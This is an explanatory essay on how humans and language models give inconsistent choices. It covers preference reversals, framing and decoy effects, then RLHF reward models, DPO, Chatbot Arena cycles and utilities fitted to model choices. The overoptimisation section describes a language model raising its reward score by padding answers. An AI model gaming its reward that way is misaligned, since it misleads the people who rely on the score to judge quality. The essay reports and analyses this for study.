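### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People often choose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets that had nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which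 they would sell each one.

We can compare choices with prices by counting the bet with the higher price as the winner. In the table, all the P bets count as one option and all the $ bets as another. The pooled row weights choices and prices equally.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Type of price | selling, imaginary | buying, imaginary | selling, real payoffs |
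| P bet chosen | 51.0% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| P bet priced higher | 11.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% |
| P bet wins, pooled | 31.3% | 46.0% | 43.5% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices in the first experiment puts the P bet 0.04 ahead, which is almost a tie. Fitted to the prices, it puts the $ bet 2.03 ahead. The pooled fit puts the $ bet 0.79 ahead, and its prediction of how often people favour the P bet is 20 percentage points too low for choices and 20 too high for prices. Pricing favours the $ bet every time, so using both formats equally often doesn't cancel the bias the way swapping the order of the options can cancel order bias.

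Random errors cannot explain the pattern. In the first experiment, 42.5% of answers combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which both formats measure the same preference, each with its own error rate. If a share p of the true preferences favour the P bet, the four combinations of answers determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The estimates from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Sampling error might push an estimate slightly over the limit, so they also tested p = 1/2, which implies that the two kinds of reversal are equally common. They rejected it in all three experiments. The students were not indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who chose the P bet rated the strength of their preference at 3.10 on average when they later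 reversed it and 3.06 when they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and not adjusting it down far enough. Selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the P bets averaged 7 cents below. When students in the second experiment instead named the most they would pay for each bet, the overpricing disappeared and reversals became less common.

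In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payoffs and asked every question three times. They interviewed one student who always chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. At his final prices, a trader could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time the trader repeated this, like someone with cyclic preferences.

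The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). It survived all their changes to the method, and reversals were more common when the students had money at stake. That comparison used the share of people choosing the P bet who then reversed, which can also rise when fewer people prefer the P bet, because a larger share of those who choose it then do so by mistake. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect among experienced casino gamblers in Las Vegas, for bets with negative as well as positive expected value.

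### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing the wording can have a similar effect even when the answer format stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% of the 152 people chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of the 155 in the second.

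Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

A fit to the "saved" wording puts the sure programme 0.94 ahead, and a fit to the "die" wording puts the risky one 1.27 ahead. Pooling equal numbers of each puts the risky programme 0.12 ahead, which makes people look nearly indifferent. If more than 56% of the questions used the "saved" wording, the pooled fit would put the sure programme ahead. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, even in the relaxed version based on majorities, neither programme would rank above the other.

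The effect has replicated many times, though usually at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples with about 6,300 people in total and found a standardised effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences of the COVID-19 outbreak* (Yamada, Ćepulić et al., 2021) describes an online survey, run during the 2020 pandemic, that included a modified version of the experiment. In that survey, 66% of respondents chose the sure programme when the question described gains, and 37% chose it when the question described losses. In all 42 countries with more than 200 respondents, the majority chose the sure programme for gains and the risky one for losses.

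Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans about loosening COVID restrictions. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. His "saved" version repeated the total of 600 when describing the sure option, which may have made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. Most of the 11 other effect estimates from 2020 that he collected were at least as large as Klein and colleagues'.

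Another objection is that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make it sensible to choose differently. When he added "exactly", the difference between the wordings fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test in *Exactly* with about two and a half times as many people and still found that the wording had a strong effect.

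The descriptions are also incomplete, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, they chose the risky option 24% of the time when outcomes were framed as gains and 48% when they were framed as losses. When both options were fully described, the figures were 25% and 35%. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

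DeKay also changed people's choices without switching from gains to losses. When the description gave only the people saved for the sure option and only the chance of saving nobody for the risky one, people chose the risky option 11% of the time. They chose it 62% of the time when the description gave only the people not saved for the sure option and only the chance of saving everyone for the risky one. A score fitted to the "gain frame" would therefore still depend heavily on which facts the experimenter mentioned.

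### Other options on the menu

The odds of choosing one option over another can also depend on what else is available, contrary to Luce's axiom. In a standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. If she would choose each bus half the time if only the buses were available, Luce's axiom implies that she will now use the car and each bus a third of the time. More plausibly, she will still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

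She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so a fit to her pairwise choices gives the car and the buses equal scores. A fit to her choices among all three puts the car 0.69 ahead of each bus. If an analyst pools equal numbers of three-way choices and choices between the car and one bus, with each bus appearing equally often, the fit puts the car 0.35 ahead. It predicts that she will drive 59% of the time when there is one bus and 41% when there are two, but she drives 50% of the time in both cases.

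The commuter's preferences are consistent. Assuming independent noise is a mistake because her utilities for the two buses rise and fall together, as in the earlier example of the bicycle with and without a bell. A random-utility model with correlated utilities can describe her.

The decoy effect, or attraction effect, is a more serious problem. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) defines it as an increase in one option's share of choices when a similar but inferior option, which people rarely choose, is added. Suppose people split evenly between a durable toaster oven and one that is easier to clean. A shop then adds a decoy, an oven that resembles the durable one but is slightly less durable and slightly harder to clean. Now 60% choose the durable oven, 38% the easy-to-clean one and 2% the decoy.

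In this example, the pairwise choices imply a tie, the three-way choices put the durable oven 0.46 ahead, and pooling them equally puts it 0.22 ahead. If the decoy had resembled the easy-to-clean oven and had the same effect, that oven would have led instead. A random-utility model can produce this result only if adding the decoy changes how often each ranking occurs. If those frequencies stay fixed, adding the decoy cannot raise the durable oven's share, because every ranking that puts it first among the three also puts it above the easy-to-clean oven.

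Dozens of consumer studies have found the decoy effect, but mostly with options described by numbers, such as a durability rating of 7.2. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports that the effect does not typically appear when people taste or see the product. A later experiment with films found no effect, and some visual experiments have found the reverse, where the decoy made people more likely to choose the other option. Some researchers reply that the decoys in the experiments that did not find the effect may not have been clearly inferior.

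### Do the preferences exist before the question?

One explanation for these results is that people have stable preferences, which some questions measure badly. An analyst could then look for the question format that gives the right scores. Slovic came to favour the other explanation, that people partly construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes easy to consider. If so, some options may have no right scores, because the answers depend on both the person and the question.

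Sometimes people have a clear preference that the framing of a question hides. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better. Only 3% of people chose that combination, but when another 86 people were shown the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

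The disease problem has no such solution, because neither programme is better in every respect. People who think harder about it may notice that their answers are inconsistent and still not know which one to change. According to Gaines, Kahneman recalled that when Tversky confronted public-health officials with their inconsistent answers, they responded with "embarrassed silence".

Experience reduces preference reversals in some experiments, but it is unclear whether it reveals existing preferences or helps to form new ones. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, which Collins and James (2015) credit with making reversals less common. In another auction experiment, people's opening prices conflicted with their choices as usual, but the dollar size of the reversals had fallen significantly by the end. This could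 mean that trading helps people discover what a bet was worth to them all along, but the result would fit equally well if they were learning a value from the market. The weaker decoy effect for products that people can see or taste is ambiguous in the same way.

Choices depend on format too, although the explanation for overpricing gives some reason to trust them more than prices. Across the 49 pairs in Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, people were more likely to choose the P bet when the $ bet carried the larger loss. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on prices, which depended more on the size of the prize. One participant in the third experiment said his assessment of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

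The researchers also interviewed 11 of the 14 participants in that experiment and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The interviewers pressed harder whenever someone resisted, so some participants may have given in without discovering a true preference. The other two refused to change anything. They insisted that both their choices and their prices reflected how they really felt, and no single score for each bet could represent both.

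## Human comparison data and the reward models trained on it

Participants in laboratory experiments compare a few dozen options, often repeatedly. Developers who train chatbots collect far more comparisons, but usually ask about each pair only once. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these choices and then use its scores to train the language model.

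### How a reward model learns

Let r(x, y) be the score that the network gives to response y to prompt x. If an annotator preferred y to another response z, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the annotator's choice. Minimising the total loss is therefore the same maximum-likelihood fit as before, with a network in place of a table of scores. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The force is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the winner is already 3 ahead, and 0.95 if it is 3 behind.

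The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, so the comparisons are no evidence that a poem with a score of 4 is better than tax advice with a score of 2.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the next stage. The developer looks for the language model π with the highest average score, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange responses that happen to score well. The best π has the form

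π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

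−log σ(β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(z | x) / π_ref(z | x)]),

which the developer can minimise by adjusting the language model itself. DPO therefore still assumes one score per response. The score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to give that response.

### What a network adds to a table of scores

Unlike a table of scores, a reward model can score a response that nobody has compared, because it learns from features that responses to different prompts share, such as accuracy, tone and length.

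Sharing also changes what counts as a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one for questions about recipes, a detailed answer to a chatty one for questions about tax, and a chatty answer to a short one for questions about grief. A network that scored style alone could not fit all three choices, because they would form a cycle, and it would give the three styles equal scores. It could fit them all if it also took the prompt into account, and this might be correct, since the best style may depend on the question. But it could fit them just as well if the annotators had simply been inconsistent.

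Human comparison data usually can't reveal cycles within a single prompt, because detecting one requires at least three responses to that prompt and a comparison of every neighbouring pair in the cycle. For example, the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments has 160,800 training pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The data also fail Ford's condition for fitting a separate finite score to each response, because one response in each pair has won every time. The reward network's scores stay finite only because responses share features and training is limited.

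Comparison data can fit Bradley-Terry for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. A developer can create artificial comparisons by pairing a response from a good generator with one from a bad generator and recording the good generator's response as the winner. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two generators work independently, the data fit Bradley-Terry exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good generator's probability of producing it and the bad generator's.

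### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Xing used these votes to test for cycles among models, treating each model as one option. The public data had 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, linked by 74 of the 496 possible pairs, with 15,001 votes in total.

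The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds. To estimate how much of this was sampling noise, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured the cyclic share each time. The share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in 0.8% of the simulations (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result.

The effect is real but very small. The best Bradley-Terry scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. For comparison, they would lose 0.08 bits on someone who chose in the direction of a cycle two times in three, and 0.0013 bits on someone who did so 52% of the time. The scores therefore typically mispredict how often one model is preferred to another by about 2 percentage points.

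The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. It stays significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each side weakens it to p = 0.06. The data pool votes from many people on many questions, so they could form cycles even if every voter had a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's example. Xing also had no control over which pairs of models the website compared.

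Xing theorizes that cycles arise when some differences are harder to notice than others. The excess of cycles over noise was largest for coding questions, where answers take more effort to check, but there were too few votes to confirm this (p = 0.088). Mathematical questions showed no excess, which seems hard to reconcile with the theory, since their answers also take effort to check.

These cycles are in comparisons between models, averaged over many questions. They provide little evidence about cycles between the individual responses that a reward model scores. Averaging could have hidden larger cycles on particular questions, or created small ones that no voter had.

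### Disagreement, inconsistency and oversight

The same split in votes gives the same fitted gap in reward between two responses, whether people waver, firmly disagree with each other, or miss an important difference.

Disagreement between people is the easiest to measure, and it is common. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. *HREF* (2024) reports average agreement of 67% across 11 kinds of task, ranging from 60% to 74%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from the Anthropic dataset, and they agreed with its labels only 56% of the time.

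Much of this disagreement may be over whether the options differ enough to choose between them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators could call a tie, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well. The standard loss doesn't account for ties, so developers have to drop them or make annotators choose.

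People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. We would expect 68% if each person's answers were independent and favoured one response 80% of the time.

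If everyone favoured the same response 80% of the time, any two people would agree 68% of the time. Agreement of around 70% between people therefore doesn't prove that they have different values. The tasks and people differed between these studies, and ten people is a small sample, so the comparison is only suggestive. Asking each person the same question more than once could show whether people disagree because their values differ or because their own answers vary. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

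Differences that annotators miss are the hardest to detect, because annotators can overlook the same flaw every time. Wu's experiment shows that people can hold their judgments loosely. After four of each participant's 20 choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a response that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet.

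These swaps came after the choice, when participants could no longer see both responses, so they do not show that the original choices were careless. A more direct test would count how often annotators missed flaws that experts had already found in the responses. Response times are less direct evidence but easier to obtain, and Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record them and could release them.

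### Ratings, rankings and wording

Annotators can rate each response separately instead of comparing two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses. They pooled three people's answers for each format and, for the ratings, counted the response with the higher rating as the winner. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

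| | Ranking: tie | Ranking: first response | Ranking: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first response | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second response | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% we would expect if they were unrelated. In three quarters of the mismatches, one format produced a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

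This looks like the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets, but different people used each format, so the mismatches include ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's ranking matched the majority of three others, counting a tie against a win as half a match, and got 62.7%. By the same measure, the two formats match 63.1% of the time. Each format's result pools three people's answers, so the match should have been somewhat further above 62.7% if the format made no difference. The format therefore probably had some effect, but these figures do not show a large one.

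A fairer test would have the same people use both formats independently. Some datasets can't be used for this test. For example, the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, instruct annotators to keep their ratings consistent with their rankings, so agreement between the two is partly a result of the instructions.

The feedback format made a clearer difference when Bansal and colleagues evaluated trained models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then compared the picks with responses from a stronger model. When people ranked the responses, the small model's win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. This advantage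 for rankings disappeared when people rated the responses instead, with gains of 5.0 percentage points from the model trained on ratings and 4.3 from the one trained on rankings.

Wording can also affect ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the 683 cases where someone had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0.

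Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave scores that differed by 15 points or more to prompts with the same meaning. They report an average shift of 17.7 points between wordings, which is hard to reconcile with only two people changing a score by that much. The survey adds little to the evidence from the two datasets.

The inconsistent annotators in the harm dataset also gave lower ratings on average. Some of this may be an effect of the scale, since anyone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistency does not fully average out. All these results come from scores given to one item at a time, and a shift of 15 points might not reverse a choice between two responses.

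In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two short routes taken by a vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and varied the question they asked. One model of people's choices assumes that they prefer the route that earned more points, and another that they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions. Changing only the question moved choices closer to whichever model the researchers were aiming for, although the effect was significant only in some settings. Training people to follow a model worked better. A developer can therefore make a model fit better by changing how people answer, without learning more about what they want.

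### Optimising against the score

Optimisation can turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer the first, which puts its score 0.405 ahead. If β is 0.1, the optimised model gives the first answer e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, times as often as the second, so the answer that 40% of people prefer almost disappears. Without the penalty it would disappear completely, which Raheja and Pochhi call preference collapse.

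The same formula magnifies errors. In the earlier example where people noticed some differences more easily than others, 60% preferred A to B, but the fit scored B 0.12 higher than A. With the same β and a reference model that gave all three answers equally often, the optimised model would choose B 77% of the time and A 23%. A perfectly even cycle does less harm because all the scores are equal, so optimisation doesn't change the model.

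Raheja and Pochhi describe a common pattern called overoptimisation. As a language model moves away from the reference model, its score keeps rising, but the true quality of its responses rises and then falls. A familiar cause is a reward model that gives longer responses slightly higher scores, so the language model can raise its score by padding its answers.

Wu measured this tendency in reward models trained on the Anthropic dataset. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 after Wu swapped 30% of them at random. Wu interprets the increase as the models relying more on surface features when the labels carry less information. Even then, length explained only about 8% of the variation in scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences also tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

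Annotators do not always favour longer answers. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, although all the responses were fairly short.

### Does one score predict well enough?

One reply to these concerns is that inconsistencies average out over many judgments, so a single score is good enough in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss this reply and concede that the effects on trained models remain an open question. The Chatbot Arena result supports the reply, since a misfit of 0.0013 bits would hardly matter for most purposes. The rise in win rate from 33.9% to 45.1% when a reward model picked the responses also supports it.

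A model could predict experts' preferences more often than the experts agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a model that writes a scoring rubric for each question predicted 65.7% of held-out preferences. The paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper limit, which would leave little room for improvement. But if every pair of reports split the experts in the same proportion, 71.4% agreement would mean an 83–17 split, and a model that always predicted the majority view would be right 83% of the time.

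Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the scores are safe to optimise. Wu found that swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Random swaps pull choice probabilities towards one half without changing which response the majority of labels favour. If 90% of people prefer a response and 16% of labels are swapped, 77% of labels still favour it, so the predicted winner is the same, but the gap between the fitted scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

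Labeling errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close comparisons than when they are random. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, about 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences changed, compared with 20% for the same number of random swaps. People are probably least consistent on such close pairs, but ordinary inconsistency would reverse only some of the labels that Wu swapped.

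Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the smaller the improvement. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the scores that the model trained on half-swapped labels gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, just as the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of two.

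## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers can also fit utilities to a language model's own choices. A model can answer tens of thousands of questions, and its earlier answers don't affect later ones unless the prompt includes them. Researchers can therefore easily repeat each question, which developers rarely do with human annotators.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems, and that some of these values are disturbing. Many later studies have reused their method.

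### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's output. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose each outcome.

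They then fitted a Thurstonian model with independent draws and a separate mean and standard deviation for each outcome. With 500 outcomes, this gives 1,000 numbers to estimate. Two of them are arbitrary, because predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by a positive number. The separate standard deviations allow for the language model's erratic choices about some outcomes, but not for cycles.

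The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the model. They then asked about new pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the model. For the same number of questions, this method predicted choices better than picking pairs at random. But if no scores fit the choices, the result depends on which pairs the researchers ask about, and they chose the later pairs using earlier fits.

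### Accuracy, probes and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, answered more consistently when the researchers repeated a question or swapped its options. These models' choices also formed fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the choices left out of the fit. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

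The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They trained the probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's activations while it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about how the model will choose, but not that the model uses it when choosing. For example, a probe might pick up how pleasant a description sounds, which larger models may also represent more clearly.

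Another test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the weighted average utility of wins by particular Democratic candidates.

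This test is more demanding than it may seem, because utilities fitted to choice frequencies need not match those from gambles, and the canteen customer's did not. But the size of the error is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the prizes' utilities are. If two prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, the correct value for an even lottery between them is 0.5, so any value between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.5.

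### What a low cycle rate proves

If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic. A rate below 1% is much lower, but it can have several causes.

One way a model can give fewer cyclic answers is to become more decisive. A respondent who follows a Bradley-Terry model and chooses A over B and B over C each two times in three will give cyclic answers 18% of the time. If both probabilities rise to 90%, the rate falls to 2%, and at 95% it is 0.5%, though the underlying scores are equally consistent in all three cases. Larger models were more decisive, so some of the fall in cycles may reflect less noise.

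*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) calculates how often cycles can occur when a chooser has no stable preferences. In its main example, the chooser compares two lotteries by drawing one outcome from each and picking the lottery with the better draw. If the chooser draws again for every comparison, the pairwise choices among three lotteries form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%.

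If the chooser instead draws a new ranking for each question, the limit is 1/3. The triangle inequality gives a short proof. Let S be the sum of P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A). Three numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the probability of a cycle in either direction is at most

(S/3)³ + (1 − S/3)³.

Since S lies between 1 and 2, this is largest at either end, where it equals 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. Condorcet's mixture reaches this limit.

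Cycles are rarer if the chooser remembers the latest draw. Suppose she compares A with B, reuses B's draw to compare B with C, and reuses C's draw to compare C with a fresh draw of A. If all three lotteries have the same continuous distribution, only 2 of the 24 possible orders of the four draws produce a cycle, so she gives cyclic answers about 8% of the time, although she has no reason to prefer any lottery. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a small number of cycles does not prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes.

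The example with memory doesn't apply to a language model that sees each question in a separate prompt. When answers are drawn independently, the cycle rate for three options can be close to zero only if one option almost always wins, or almost always loses, against both others. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence of some stable ordering, but the choice between the other two options can still be 50/50.

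The ordering may also be very coarse. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from terrible to wonderful. It always chooses the outcome from the better group, and tosses a coin once for each pair within a group. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all come from the same group. This is true of 4% of triples, and a quarter of those form a cycle, so the overall cycle rate is 1%. A single ranking would predict about 90% of the model's choices, because 80% of pairs come from different groups and the ranking would get half of the rest right. With ten groups, the cycle rate would be 0.25% and the ranking would predict about 95% of choices.

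Obvious comparisons also helped in a later study of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios five times in each order. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled sets of three scenarios formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.79% of the pairs.

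Two thirds of these pairs compared scenarios of different kinds. A model could always rank scenarios that followed a principle above neutral ones, and neutral ones above those that contradicted a principle, but choose at random between scenarios of the same kind. Such a model would produce cycles 2.7% of the time, and a fitted ranking would predict about 84% of its choices. GPT-5.1 did better than that, so it also had some consistent ordering among scenarios of the same kind.

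Random sampling is also likely to miss cycles that occur only in a few special sets of options, like those Tversky designed for people. A later section covers stronger tests. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports one of these tests and found that pooling a model's choices can produce a transitive order that matches none of the separate sets of choices.

### Scoring only the winner

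When Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy, they counted a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher utility. A prediction that the model will choose an outcome 51% of the time therefore counts as correct if the model chose it every time, and as wrong if the model chose it 49% of the time.

Accuracy of this kind tests whether the outcomes are in the right order, but hardly tests the distances between them. For example, no mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities of the second canteen customer described earlier. Yet her Bradley-Terry scores would count as correct on both pairs where she had a preference, even though they predicted that she would choose the option she preferred two times in three and she chose it 29 times in 30.

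Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researchers ask about, since close pairs are harder to predict. Autenrieth measured accuracy on the same pairs he used for the fit, though with so many pairs per scenario this probably made little difference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 fits of the same kind for various models and types of outcome. All predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, which the researchers treated as a sanity check before testing behaviour.

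### Order bias recorded as indifference

Some models chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and others chose "B". In pairs where the models had no strong preference, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often favoured "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". When a model chooses the same letter in both orders, averaging over them gives a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian fit treats as indifference.

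Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model has to choose between two options it is indifferent to, it expresses this by always picking the same letter, whichever order the options come in. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

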